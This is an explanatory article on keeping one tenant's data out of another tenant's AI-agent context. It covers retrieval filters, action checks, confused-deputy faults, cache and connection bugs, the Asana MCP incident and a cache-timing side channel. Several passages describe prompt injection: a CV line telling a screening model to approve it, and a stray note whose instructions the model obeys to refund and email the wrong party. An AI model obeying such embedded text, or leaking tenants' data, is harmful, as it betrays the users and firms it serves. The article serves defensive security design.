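# Multi-tenant AI agents: limiting the damage when one tenant's data reaches another's agent

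## The agent, its tenants and the ways leaked data does harm

A multi-tenant AI agent is a program that uses a language model to do work for several tenants from one shared system. A *tenant* is a customer, department or project whose data the system must keep separate from other tenants' data. Before the model produces output, it reads a *context*, which consists of the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, documents fetched by a search, and the results of earlier steps. If a bug puts one tenant's document into another tenant's context, that context is *contaminated*. The model may then repeat the document's contents, act on them, send them to a third party or store them.

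Operators mostly rely on two safeguards. A *retrieval filter* restricts which stored records a search may return to the model. With *execution-time authorisation*, ordinary software checks just before an action runs that this user and this tenant may perform it. Execution-time authorisation alone protects an operator less than it may seem to, because it can stop a refund on the wrong firm's invoice but cannot stop the model from reading that invoice.

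### Why tenants share a system

Multi-tenancy is older than AI agents. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) lists pooled resources that serve many consumers among the cloud's five essential characteristics. Amazon Web Services describes software companies that serve all their tenants from a single code base while keeping each tenant's data behind access controls. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) names business units, customers and partners as typical tenants of an AI agent.

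Providers have tenants share infrastructure to reduce costs. Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat point out that giving each tenant its own document store, model server and tools makes the bill grow with the number of tenants, even if they use the system little, and that each copy needs its own maintenance. With N tenants and M models, full separation takes N × M model servers, while sharing takes M. They consider it safe to share the model as long as each context holds only data that the current request may use, a property known as *context isolation*.

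*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), still a standard reference on access control, warns that every shared mechanism "represents a potential information path between users". In a shared agent, the search index, tool server, conversation store and log are all such mechanisms.

### How a document reaches the model

A model does not learn the contents of a firm's invoices in training, so the system has to look them up. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Ahead of time, a program splits each document into chunks, passages short enough to search and quote. A second model turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. An index stores the vectors with the text and any tags the operator attaches, such as the owner's name.

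An agent handles a request in roughly the steps Microsoft describes in its guidance on secure multi-tenant RAG. An identity provider authenticates the user. The application passes the user's question and authorisation token to an orchestrator, the software that runs the steps around the model. The orchestrator searches the data store, adds what it finds to the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. The search ranks chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's vector, by shared keywords, or by both, and returns the top few.

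That ranking does not take ownership into account. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorisation gap, meaning that a chunk can be the best match for a question and still belong to someone else. To measure it, they created three synthetic tenants with 100 documents each on partly overlapping topics, then sent 300 queries in which a user from one tenant asked about another's material. Without a filter, 98 to 100% of these queries returned at least one chunk that the user had no right to see. This shows that similarity search alone does not prevent access across tenants, but it does not estimate how often ordinary questions return another tenant's data, because these queries were designed to find it.

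### How the model's output becomes an action

Unlike a chatbot, an agent has tools, which are functions that search a database, send an email or issue a refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs they take. The model writes a structured request, such as the name of the refund tool with an invoice number and an amount. Other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the updated conversation and either makes another request or gives a final answer, so a single task may repeat this loop many times.

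The *action boundary* is the point at which other software carries out the request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission checks belong here, because the user's identity, the requested operation and the applicable policy come together at this point. The paper counts both reads, such as database lookups, and writes, such as payments, as actions. It also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools.

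The values a model puts in a request deserve suspicion. In conventional software, a programmer's code or a user's click determines which invoice number goes to the refund service. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Stochastic Deputy* that in an agent, the model generates that number, and everything in the context shapes it, including whatever the agent has retrieved. Because the context usually persists from one turn to the next, a stray document that arrives early in a task can still affect a much later request.

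### A refund request at Acorn

Suppose a billing agent serves two firms, Acorn and Birch. Both sell office furniture and use the agent to manage the invoices they send to their customers. The agent can search invoices, issue refunds, send email and save notes to long-term memory.

An Acorn employee writes that a dental practice has paid twice for the same six chairs, and asks the agent to refund the duplicate invoice. The orchestrator authenticates her and runs a search, but the filter that should have confined it to Acorn's records fails. The results include Acorn's invoice to the dental practice, now 60 days old. An invoice that Birch sent to a law firm ranks above it, also for six chairs and also flagged as a possible duplicate. The Birch invoice shows the law firm's name, a negotiated price, a 90-day refund period and a note to Birch's staff. Acorn's refund period is 30 days.

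Nobody has attacked anything. The *working tenant*, the one the current task concerns, is Acorn. The employee's *entitlement*, the set of tenants her credential may reach, is also only Acorn. An outside accountant who keeps the books of both firms would have a wider entitlement but would still work for only one of them at a time.

### Six paths from one contaminated context

The most obvious harm comes from the model's reply. It describes the duplicate as an invoice to a named law firm for six chairs at a stated price, so the Acorn employee learns a competitor's customer and its terms. A check at the action boundary can't prevent this because no tool has run since the search.

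*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested five models of the 2024 generation on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario included private data that the task did not require. When a single agent did the work, the rate of leakage into its final output was 43.2%. The rate does not transfer to Acorn, because newer models may do better and the private data in these scenarios did not belong to a rival tenant. It is still reason enough to avoid relying on the model to withhold private data. Arceo and Narsing base their design on the assumption that the model may leak any context it receives. Even a partial leak can do harm. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), which compares leakage through memory, retrieval and tools, reports that leaks through retrieval were often frequent but partial. In Acorn's case, a partial leak might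 reveal the price without the law firm's name.

Birch fares worse if the model copies Birch's invoice number into the refund request. Arceo and Narsing note that agents tend to call tools with the agent's own credentials rather than the user's. If the billing agent's credential covers both firms and the refund service checks only that credential, the service will send Birch's money to Birch's customer at the request of someone at Acorn.

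Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, meaning one that somebody tricks or misleads into using its own authority for something the requester should not get. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name and describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

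Hardy refused to blame the code that wrote the debugging output, which had been correct until someone added the licence. He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. The billing agent has the same problem. It holds the provider's credential for both firms and is acting on a request from one Acorn employee, but it presents only the credential to the refund service.

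The contaminated context can also cause a wrong refund when the request itself looks correct. Suppose the model picks the right Acorn invoice but takes the 90-day refund period from the Birch document, and pays out on day 60 when Acorn's terms allow 30 days. The request has an Acorn user, an Acorn invoice and the right amount, and it contains no Birch data. Acorn has paid money it did not owe, even though Birch may have lost no secret. If the two periods were swapped, the agent would have refused a refund that Acorn did owe. This kind of error is hard to find afterwards because the record of the tool call looks like that of any other refund.

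The employee next asks the agent to email the dentist to confirm the refund. She is allowed to use the email tool and the dentist is a legitimate recipient, but the agent explains the mix-up by mentioning the law firm's order and its price. Saltzer and Schroeder define *confinement* as letting a program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An agent that can read an invoice and write free text to outsiders is not confined, however carefully the operator vets the list of recipients.

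Leaked data can also spread from the conversation to other parts of the system. The agent saves a note on how it resolved the case, including Birch's details, and the monitoring software copies the whole context into a log. A week later, another Acorn employee asks about chair invoices and the agent loads the note. Birch's details are now in that context too, even though the search worked correctly this time. Repairing the search filter during that week would not have prevented this.

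Reviews that look only at an agent's replies tend to miss data that leaks elsewhere. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent. In their tests of systems with several agents, the leakage rate was 27.2% in final outputs, 46.7% in shared memory and 68.8% in messages between agents. By their count, an audit of final outputs alone would have missed 41.7% of the violations. They also list logs and saved files as places where data escapes, but their large-scale measurements do not cover those.

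The remaining way the leak can do harm is through the note to Birch's staff, which tells them to refund in full if the customer disputes the invoice and to copy Birch's accounts department on the correspondence. In Acorn's context, the model may follow these instructions, refund the wrong sum, and email details of Acorn's customer to Birch, so that data leaks in both directions.

Text in a document can work as a command because a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. In his example, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. Such attacks are called *prompt injection*, but the same mechanism can operate without an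 attacker, as the Birch note illustrates.

David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that this flaw can ever be fully fixed. Baig and colleagues reach a similar view from a formal definition. Their "stochastic deputy" has more authority than a given request needs, chooses how to use that authority by a process with no guarantee of correctness, and receives instructions and data through one channel. Tymshare could at least change its system so that the compiler specified whose authority it was using. Baig and colleagues observe that passing any number of tests only bounds a model's failure rate and does not rule out failure.

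### Which control stops which harm

A third kind of safeguard, besides the retrieval filter and the action check, is the *output control*, software that inspects text before it enters a reply, a message or a store and blocks or removes what should not go there. The table shows what each safeguard can do about the Birch invoice when it works as intended and the other two are absent.

| Path | Retrieval filter | Execution-time authorisation | Output control |
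|---|---|---|---|
| The reply discloses Birch's data | Stops it | No effect | Stops what it recognises |
| The refund tool runs on Birch's invoice | Removes the likeliest source of the wrong number | Stops it, if the check ties the invoice to Acorn | No effect |
| An Acorn refund follows Birch's terms | Stops it | No effect: the user, tenant and invoice are all correct | No effect |
| A permitted email carries Birch's data | Stops it | No effect if it checks only sender and recipient | Stops what it recognises, if it covers email |
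| Memory or logs keep Birch's data | Stops it | Little effect: the write itself is permitted | Stops what it recognises, if it covers stores |
| Text in Birch's document acts as an instruction | Stops it | Stops actions outside the user's permissions, and no others | May catch Birch's data on its way out, but not the altered behaviour |

The retrieval filter has by far the best column in the table, since data that never enters the context cannot spread any further. But the filter covers only data that comes in by search, so it does nothing about a contaminated memory note or a tool that returns the wrong firm's record. It can also fail, as it does at the start of the Acorn case. The other controls matter as *backstops*, which limit harm after an earlier control has failed.

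As a backstop, the action check is strong against a wrong refund, where the damage is immediate and may be hard to reverse, but weak against most other harms. Even for refunds, much depends on what the check compares. If the outside accountant makes the request while working for Acorn, a check of the accountant's entitlement allows a refund on Birch's invoice, because the accountant may also reach Birch. The check catches the error only if it compares the invoice's tenant with the working tenant. Baig and colleagues make the same point about attacks: if the model chooses the tenant and the service checks only entitlement, one successful injection exposes every tenant the user may reach.

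The table lists no backstop for the refund on Birch's terms. A refund service that calculated the refund period from Acorn's own records would catch it, but that is a business rule, and somebody has to write one for each decision of this kind.

### The principles behind the layers

Most of the reasoning here predates language models. Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. They reasoned that nobody knew how to build a system without flaws, but that good habits would at least make the flaws fewer and less serious. Two of the eight principles apply directly to agents.

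*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should have only the permissions the job requires. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" says that the principle primarily "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". If the billing agent handled the employee's request with a credential that reached only Acorn's invoices, a refund request with Birch's number in it would fail. An agent that only answers questions about invoices should not have a refund tool.

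*Complete mediation* is Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". They were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. For an agent, the rule means checking every search, tool call and write to memory. Authenticating the employee once at the start of a conversation and trusting everything that follows is not enough. Surapani and colleagues use the same principle to argue for checks at the action boundary.

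Even complete mediation controls only access to a document, not what happens to its contents once the model has received it, whether legitimately or by mistake. Saltzer and Schroeder treated control after release as a separate and more demanding goal, which they called "putting strings on information", and described the few computer systems that attempted it in 1975 as incomplete. One of these, ADEPT, tracked the classification of everything that went into a new file and gave the file the highest level it found. Similarly, the billing agent could mark everything it writes after reading a Birch document as possibly containing Birch's data.

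*Defence in depth* is the practice of relying on several barriers instead of one. NIST's glossary entry for *defense-in-depth* describes a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across several layers of an organisation. An official definition from Oman, reproduced in Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, states more directly that the purpose of having several layers is to guard against the failure of any one component. Saltzer and Schroeder's nearest equivalent is *separation of privilege*, the idea that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, provided that different people or programs hold the keys.

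Two controls in an agent can easily depend on the same data, so that a single fault defeats both. Suppose the retrieval filter and the refund check both read the tenant's name from the same session record, and a bug writes "Birch" into it during an Acorn employee's request. The filter will fetch Birch's invoices, and the check will approve a refund on one of them.

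## How another tenant's data gets into the context

About ten faults can put Birch's data in front of Acorn's agent, including a wrong tenant name in a session record. They arise at every stage, from indexing a document to adding a tool result to the conversation. Few cause an error message. For example, a search that returns Birch's invoice to an Acorn employee is a valid query with matching rows, so it finishes normally and the log records a success.

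### Why a missing filter is the typical fault

A developer who writes a new invoice search and tests it on one firm's records gets the right results even if the search has no tenant filter. The missing filter changes the results only when the same table also holds a second tenant's records, and even then the program runs without an error.

Baig and colleagues point out that when each tool applies its own tenant filter, n tools that read m tables give on the order of n × m places where someone can forget it. A billing agent with 30 tools and 20 tables has up to 600 of these places, though most tools will touch only a few tables. If its developers got 99.5% of the 600 right, three gaps would remain. Every new tool would add more chances to forget the filter.

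User complaints are a poor guide to these gaps. An employee whose own invoices are missing from the results will probably call support the same day, but one who receives an extra invoice may not notice, especially if the model has blended it into a summary. An operator who relies on complaints will therefore loosen filters that are too strict but hear little about those that are too loose.

### Wrong owners and old permissions in the index

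The earliest fault happens when a document enters the index and gets the wrong tenant's tag. Suppose an import job tags each document with the tenant whose folder it came from, and someone drops a batch of Birch's invoices into Acorn's folder. Every chunk of those invoices gets Acorn's tag, so the retrieval filter, working as designed, returns them to Acorn's staff.

If an import job tags a chunk with the wrong tenant, no later check that reads the same tag can catch the error. A refund service can still catch it by looking up the invoice's owner in the billing database, because the import job didn't change that record. Operators can find wrong tags by comparing a sample from the index with the owners in the original system. Searching each tenant's chunks for other tenants' names is a cruder test, but it is easy to run.

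A filter that requires an exact match with "Acorn" hides an untagged document from everyone, while one that treats untagged documents as common material, such as public help pages, shows it to everyone. Baig and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the rows in one busy table of a hotel-management database had no tenant key. Their filter hid all of those rows, which kept them from leaking but could leave totals and averages badly incomplete. Someone investigating such a gap might make untagged rows visible to all, which would expose them to other tenants. Checking for these problems involves counting the untagged records and finding the exact rule the filter applies to them.

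Permissions also go out of date. An index holds a copy of each document and usually a copy of its permissions at the time of import. Suppose Birch shares a price list with Acorn for a joint bid and stops sharing it a month later. Acorn loses access to the original file at once, but the index keeps the old permission until the next synchronisation, so the agent can still quote the price list to an Acorn employee who can no longer open it. One of the few visible symptoms is an answer whose source link leads to an "access denied" page.

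Some synchronisation jobs never pick up a change in permissions, because they process only files whose contents have changed. Moving a file or ceasing to share it may not change its contents or modification date. An operator should withdraw access to a test document and measure how long the agent can still find it.

Deletion can fail in a similar way. Many systems mark a record as deleted but keep it, a practice known as soft deletion. Baig and colleagues found live records that belonged to tenants already marked as deleted. Filtering by tenant number kept each tenant's data separate but still returned these business records, which should have disappeared with their owner. The team's software also relied on a manually written list of the tables that used soft deletion. Three entries were wrong, and one of these errors caused the software to return deleted rows. The team's tests now compare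 the list with the live database on every run.

### The wrong tenant before the search begins

Even with a perfect index, an agent can retrieve another tenant's data if the system misidentifies whose records the user may read. Baig and colleagues report finding such a fault during development. Their system determines a user's access from group names in the identity provider, each of which contains a tenant number. The code that read the number accepted any character that Unicode, the standard for encoding text, classes as a decimal digit. A group name written with Arabic-Indic digits therefore gave access to the same tenant as the name with ordinary digits, although an administrator would have seen two different groups. The corrected code accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

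Administrators can cause the same harm without a bug by adding someone to the wrong group. Baig and colleagues call the result "a correct system serving a wrong policy" and say their design can't prevent it. Entitlements can also go out of date. If the outside accountant's token lists both Acorn and Birch, and Birch dismisses the accountant on Monday, the agent may keep giving the accountant Birch's records until the token expires.

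None of these faults produces an unusual query in the log, so the list of entitlements is the place to look for them. Usually only a small group of users can access more than one tenant, and an administrator can check whether each of them should still have that access.

### A search whose filter is missing or does not hold

The Acorn case is one example of this failure. In the simplest version, a developer writes a search call without a tenant condition. The unfiltered call is often a secondary one that is easy to overlook. An agent may run a keyword search alongside the vector search, try a broader search when the first returns nothing, or fetch the neighbours of a matching chunk to give the model more to read. Each of these is a separate call, so a filter on the main search doesn't apply to it.

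A tenant filter can also fail because of how a query combines its conditions. SQL, the standard database query language, evaluates AND before OR. If a developer writes "tenant is Acorn AND status is open OR flagged as duplicate", the database returns Acorn's open invoices and every tenant's flagged duplicates. Brackets around "status is open OR flagged as duplicate" would restrict both to Acorn. Baig and colleagues' software adds such brackets automatically. When the team tested it with four conditions designed to widen the search, the results still contained only the permitted tenant's rows.

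In the other common mistake, code that builds a filter from a user's list of tenants adds no filter when the list is empty, so a user with access to no tenants can see every tenant's data. The system has to fail closed, returning nothing when information is missing. Baig and colleagues' software turns an empty list into the condition "1 = 0", which no row can satisfy. A test user with no tenants is a convenient way to check for this whole category of fault, because any row that user receives is evidence of one.

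### A join that filters only the first table

A *join* is a query that combines rows from two tables, such as each invoice with the customer's contact details. A condition that limits the invoices to Acorn's does not also limit the customer records to Acorn's. Suppose the dental practice buys from both firms, and the billing system keeps one shared record for it, which Birch created and where Birch noted its own credit terms. Acorn's search correctly finds only Acorn's invoices, but the join then attaches Birch's notes to one of them.

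Whether another tenant's data gets into the context depends on how often one tenant's rows point to another's. Baig and colleagues audited the relationships between tables across the hotel-management database's whole schema, which avoided cherry-picking. About two fifths of the relationships crossed a tenant boundary at least once. In the worst one, 15.72% of rows did.

Records crossed between hotels because of an ordinary design decision to share a guest registry. A returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a record that another hotel created. In the worst relationship, every crossing record the team inspected contained a name and a telephone number.

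A developer could not have guessed which joins were dangerous. Another relationship from the same table crossed a boundary in only 0.0014% of rows, about one in 70,000, so a quick manual test would almost certainly have missed it. Baig and colleagues conclude that neither table names nor traffic volume reliably estimates the risk.

The audit covers one database over three days, and the team withholds the number of tables and relationships for commercial reasons, so the two-fifths figure may not apply to other systems. The percentages count references that cross a boundary, and these leak data only when a query follows them without filtering the second table. Still, the percentages show that a correct filter on the main table is weak evidence of isolation.

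This fault can also be missing from the audit log. In an earlier version of the team's software, tool authors wrote joins as free text, and the log recorded only the first table. A query that exposed guests' details therefore looked like an ordinary search for bookings in the log. The current version requires authors to declare each joined table so that the software can filter and log it.

Filtering both tables can leave a hotel's front desk with a booking and no guest details if the booking points to a guest record that another hotel owns. The proper remedy may be for each hotel to keep its own copy of the record, but a developer under pressure may remove the second filter instead.

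### Caches that mix up tenants

To save time and money, an application may store a search result or a whole answer and reuse it when the same request comes again. It files each result under a *cache key*. If the key consists only of the question, and one firm asks "Which invoices are possible duplicates?", the next firm to ask the same question receives the first firm's result. Even a flawless filter in the database can't prevent this, because the second request never reaches the database.

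Some caches for language models match questions by meaning, using the same kind of vectors as document search. If the cache key omits the tenant, this makes leaks between firms more likely, because their questions can match even when worded differently. A key that includes the tenant but not the user can still cause a smaller leak inside one firm, such as when a junior colleague receives an answer about salaries that was meant for a manager.

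Wrong cache hits are hard to reproduce because they depend on who asked first and disappear when the stored result expires. By the time an engineer repeats the employee's question, the system may run a fresh search and return a correct answer. Unusually fast responses are a clue, but it is more dependable to list every cache between the user and the database and check in the code what goes into each key. The list should include caches inside libraries, which the operator's developers may never have configured.

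### Connections that keep the last user's scope

Opening a database connection takes time, so applications commonly keep a pool of open connections and lend one to each request. Some also record in the connection which tenants the current user may reach, so that the database can filter rows. *Row-level security*, a database feature that restricts which rows a session can read or change regardless of the query it sends, often relies on this record. If a request for Birch returns its connection to the pool still set to allow access to Birch, and the next request, from an Acorn employee, fails to replace that setting, the employee reads Birch's rows.

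Baig and colleagues regard this as the least obvious of their design assumptions. Every query is correct, and the audit trail shows nothing wrong. They avoided the danger by opening a new connection for each request. They first described the overhead as negligible, but later measured a median connection setup time of 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Their requests travelled through a private network link to a distant copy of the database, so a system with a nearby database would lose less time.

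The team withdrew its earlier claim and now thinks a pool that resets the scope each time it lends a connection would be the better design. It has not built one because a faulty reset would cause the leak it wants to avoid. It also suspects that someone trying to speed up the system is most likely to reintroduce the fault, which is plausible given the delay of more than half a second per request.

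The fault tends to stay hidden in testing, where one person uses the system at a time and keeps getting a connection with the right scope. It appears under load and looks random. Reviewers should check that the code that runs when a connection leaves the pool sets the scope every time and discards the connection if that step fails. Programs that keep the "current tenant" in a variable shared by simultaneous requests have the same weakness, even when no database is involved.

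### Conversation history and memory

The orchestrator saves the conversation between requests and reloads it for the next turn. If it files conversations under an identifier that two tenants can share, such as the email address of someone who works for both, it can load the wrong one. Long-term memory can also expose one tenant's data to another, because operators sometimes keep an agent's general lessons from past cases in one store for all customers. They assume that a lesson such as "check for duplicates before refunding" belongs to no particular customer, but a lesson can easily include details of the case it came from, as the note about the law firm's chairs did.

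One tenant's data can end up in another tenant's context even when every component works as designed. For example, the outside accountant is allowed to read both Birch's and Acorn's data. The accountant asks about Birch's overdue invoices, and the agent fetches them. When the accountant later turns to Acorn in the same conversation, the working tenant changes but Birch's invoices stay in the history, even though no query broke a rule.

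These faults typically show up as an answer that mentions something neither the user nor any search in the current session supplied. The search logs will look normal, so an investigator has to examine what the orchestrator loaded before the first search. Most of the risk depends on which identifiers the system uses to file history and memory, and on whether it starts a new context when the working tenant changes.

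A system can separate its users without separating each user's projects. The post *ChatGPT* on the security blog Embrace The Red describes how OpenAI's chatbot once ran code for all of a user's custom assistants in a single container, an isolated environment with its own files. Each user had a separate container, but all of a user's assistants could read and overwrite a file uploaded for one of them. For someone who used a different assistant for each client to keep their work apart, the projects were the tenants, and each client's assistant could reach the other clients' uploaded files. OpenAI fixed the fault in May 2024.

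### Tools that return too much

An agent gets much of its data by requesting specific records, such as invoice 4471, rather than by searching. Developers who remember to filter a list of invoices by tenant may forget to do the same for a single invoice, because the number seems specific enough. Without that filter, a tool whose credential covers all tenants will return the invoice no matter which tenant owns it. The wrong number can come from a user's typing error, a contaminated note or the model's mistake.

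Another tenant's record usually looks like a normal result. An operator therefore has to check which credential each tool uses and what that credential would retrieve if the number in the request belonged to another tenant. Tools that pass requests to another company's service need the same check, since the filter that separates tenants may be in that company's code.

The best-documented public incident of this kind occurred at Asana, which sells project management software. On 1 May 2025, Asana launched an experimental, opt-in server for the Model Context Protocol. AI assistants can use the server to read a customer's projects, create tasks and generate reports, according to Asana's documentation. The bug behind the incident seems to have been in the server from its first release, according to UpGuard (2025), a security company that published extracts from Asana's notice to customers.

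Asana discovered the bug on 4 June, 34 days after launch. It warned each customer that the bug "could have potentially exposed certain information from your Asana domain" to other users of the server. The exposure extended to projects, teams, tasks and other objects, within the permissions of the person using the server. Asana said the cause was not a hack, and UpGuard found no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another customer's data.

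Asana says it took the server down as soon as it discovered the bug. In its public status updates, which IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025) reproduces, it announced only "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentioned a bug on 16 June. It also wrote that day to every customer with a user on the server. The server came back online on 17 June, but customers had to reconnect manually because Asana had reset all connections.

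Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the bug affected about 1,000 of its more than 130,000 customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. Because Asana notified everyone who had used the server, "affected" may mean only that the bug could have exposed a customer's data. Asana offered customers logs of their users' activity and asked them to check what they had retrieved and delete anything that was not theirs. This works only if people recognise another company's tasks, possibly weeks later and after a model has summarised them.

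Asana has said very little about the cause. Jessica Lyons reported in *The Register* that the company's incident report gave no details of the coding error. An editor of SANS's security newsletter *NewsBites* (2025) attributed the bug to incomplete enforcement of access control, but this was his own interpretation, and it would fit almost any fault in a tool server. A missing filter, a badly chosen cache key or a reused connection could each have led to the same notice, so any more specific explanation is a guess.

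The case does show how long such a fault can last. An established software company's tool server answered requests for almost five weeks before the company found that one customer's users might be able to read another's data.

### Separate containers, shared services

Agents that write and run code usually do so in containers, one for each user or session. Containers give limited protection if they can all reach the same service and leave information there. In September 2026, Check Point Research, a security company's research group, published *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, which describes such a gap in ChatGPT. Containers belonging to different accounts could exchange information through a shared internal service, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). In the researchers' demonstration, data from one user's connected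 email account reached another ChatGPT account.

This attack required someone to first get a malicious instruction into the victim's session, whereas a bad cache key leaks data without an attacker. The channel no longer existed when Check Point completed its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had decommissioned the service. Check Point also warned that other AI platforms may carry similar risks, according to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*.

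Testing the containers alone would not have exposed the problem, because it lay in what they shared. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared mechanisms suggests a way to find similar problems. An operator can list every service that one tenant's container can write to and another's can read from, including file stores, log collectors and message queues. Every service on the list is a possible route between tenants, even if nobody designed it to carry customers' data.

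### Side channels in shared inference caches

A *side channel* reveals information through a measurable by-product of a computation, such as the time it takes. It can therefore leak information between tenants without placing any data in the wrong context. In shared language models, the main example is the *inference cache*.

Before a model can answer, the server must process the whole prompt, which produces a large set of intermediate numbers. Many servers cache these numbers and reuse them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same text, so the new answer starts sooner. If all tenants share the cache, someone at Acorn can guess how a prompt Birch may have used begins, send that text, and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent the same text. By varying the guess, the attacker could try to find out which law firm appears in Birch's prompts.

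An inference cache reuses numbers only for text that Acorn itself supplied, so the model receives no new text and its answer contains nothing of Birch's. Acorn learns only that its guess was probably right, whereas the cache of search results that mixed up two firms' duplicates exposed Birch's data. If a bug made the server reuse the wrong entry in the inference cache, the model would work from Birch's text, and the context would again be contaminated.

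The attack takes a lot of work because the guess must match from the first character, network delays make the timing harder to measure, and cache entries soon expire. It works best on short secrets inside predictable text, such as a name in a standard form. The guessing fails if every prompt has an identifier near its start that the attacker cannot know or insert.

Retrieval filters and action checks do not stop this leak, because Acorn's request involves no forbidden document or action. The operator can prevent it by making the tenant part of the cache key, so that one firm's request never reuses work cached for another. This gives up some of the savings that led the operator to share the model, but the operator's standard instructions contain no customer data and can stay in a common cache.

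## Filtering before the model reads anything

Many of the faults that bring Birch's data into Acorn's context do so through a search, so the search is a good place to stop them. An operator can filter the results in several ways, which differ in price and in what happens when a developer forgets a step. Some also hide many of Acorn's own documents from Acorn.

### Relevance and permission are separate conditions

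A vector search ranks texts by meaning, regardless of who owns them. An operator could add the owner's name to the text before computing the vector, but this would only change the ranking slightly, and a very good match from Birch could still rank above a mediocre one from Acorn.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), vector databases first arrived without the access controls that relational databases had developed over forty years, and early releases of several had no authentication at all. The same work warns against treating vectors as anonymous numbers. An attacker can reconstruct most of a text from its vector, so anyone who can read the vector store can in effect read the documents.

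Arceo and Narsing write the missing requirement as a condition on every document. For a query q from a user u, a secure search of the collection D returns only this set:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here θ is the lowest relevance score that the operator accepts, and P is the access policy, which gives "permit" or "deny" for each user and document. Suppose θ is 0.70, Birch's invoice scores 0.92 and Acorn's scores 0.88. Both scores are above θ, but P denies the Acorn employee access to Birch's invoice whatever its score, so she gets only Acorn's.

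The formula's P depends on the user and the document but not on the task, so it lets the outside accountant retrieve Birch's invoices while working for Acorn. To prevent this, the designer needs a policy that also depends on which tenant the user is working for.

The order of filtering and ranking also matters, because the formula describes a set, whereas most systems return a fixed number of results, such as the five best. A system that filters first picks the five best of Acorn's own chunks, but one that picks the five best overall and then discards other firms' chunks may leave Acorn with nothing.

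### Where to separate the tenants

The table compares four designs. *Recall* is the share of the results a perfect search would return that the actual search finds.

| Design | Cost | Recall | If a developer makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate stack for each tenant | Highest: every tenant needs its own storage, model server and upkeep | Filtering loses nothing | A missing filter exposes no other tenant, but a request to the wrong stack can expose everything in it |
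| Separate index or namespace for each tenant | Moderate: many indexes, plus copies of shared documents | Filtering loses nothing | A wrong name opens the wrong tenant's index; the effect of a missing name depends on the database |
| Shared index, filtered during the search | Low storage, some extra search work | Excellent to poor, depending on the database | A missing filter searches every tenant's data |
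| Shared index, filtered after the search | Low storage, little extra work unless the search fetches many more results | Poor for small tenants | A missing filter lets every tenant's chunks into the prompt |

Separate indexes take little extra storage when tenants share few documents. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) compares one index for everybody with one index per role. A role's index holds only what that role may read, so it needs no filter, but a document that ten roles may read takes up space in ten indexes. In the paper's small example with three roles, this increased storage by half. Duplication would add little storage for Acorn and Birch, which share almost no documents, but more for departments of one company, whose permissions overlap heavily.

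Having many indexes also takes up memory, and switching between them takes time. Small tenants may not need a specialised index, though, because comparing the question with every chunk is faster for a small collection.

Han and colleagues propose a compromise for overlapping permissions. Their software groups chunks by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage budget. In tests with one role per query, it was 2.24 to 5.60 times faster than SIEVE, an earlier method. Merging saves space, but it can put chunks that a role is not allowed to read into an index that role searches, so those searches still need a filter.

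Separate indexes can improve search. *Curator* (2024) points out that a tenant's own index can follow the distribution of that tenant's material, whereas a search of a shared index may scan too small an area to find enough of the tenant's chunks. Separate indexes also make data easier to remove. According to Han and colleagues, deleting one role's vectors from a shared index can break the links between the remaining vectors and force a complete rebuild.

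The main security benefit is that a developer can no longer cause a leak just by leaving out a tenant condition. A *namespace*, a named compartment in a shared database, provides this benefit only if the database rejects queries that don't specify one. An operator should test this before relying on the design. Neither arrangement helps if the session record contains the wrong tenant's name, because the software will then open Birch's index for an Acorn employee.

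### Filtering during the search

Comparing a question with every vector in a large index is slow, so vector databases usually search approximately. A common method, HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), builds a graph by linking each vector to its near neighbours. The search starts at one vector and moves to neighbours closer to the question, keeping a queue of the best candidates. It stops when the candidates no longer improve.

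To filter during the search, the database checks which vectors belong to Acorn and returns only those. It still has to pass through Birch's vectors, because they lie on the paths between Acorn's. If Acorn owns a small share of the index, the search may reach its limit while examining vectors it can't return.

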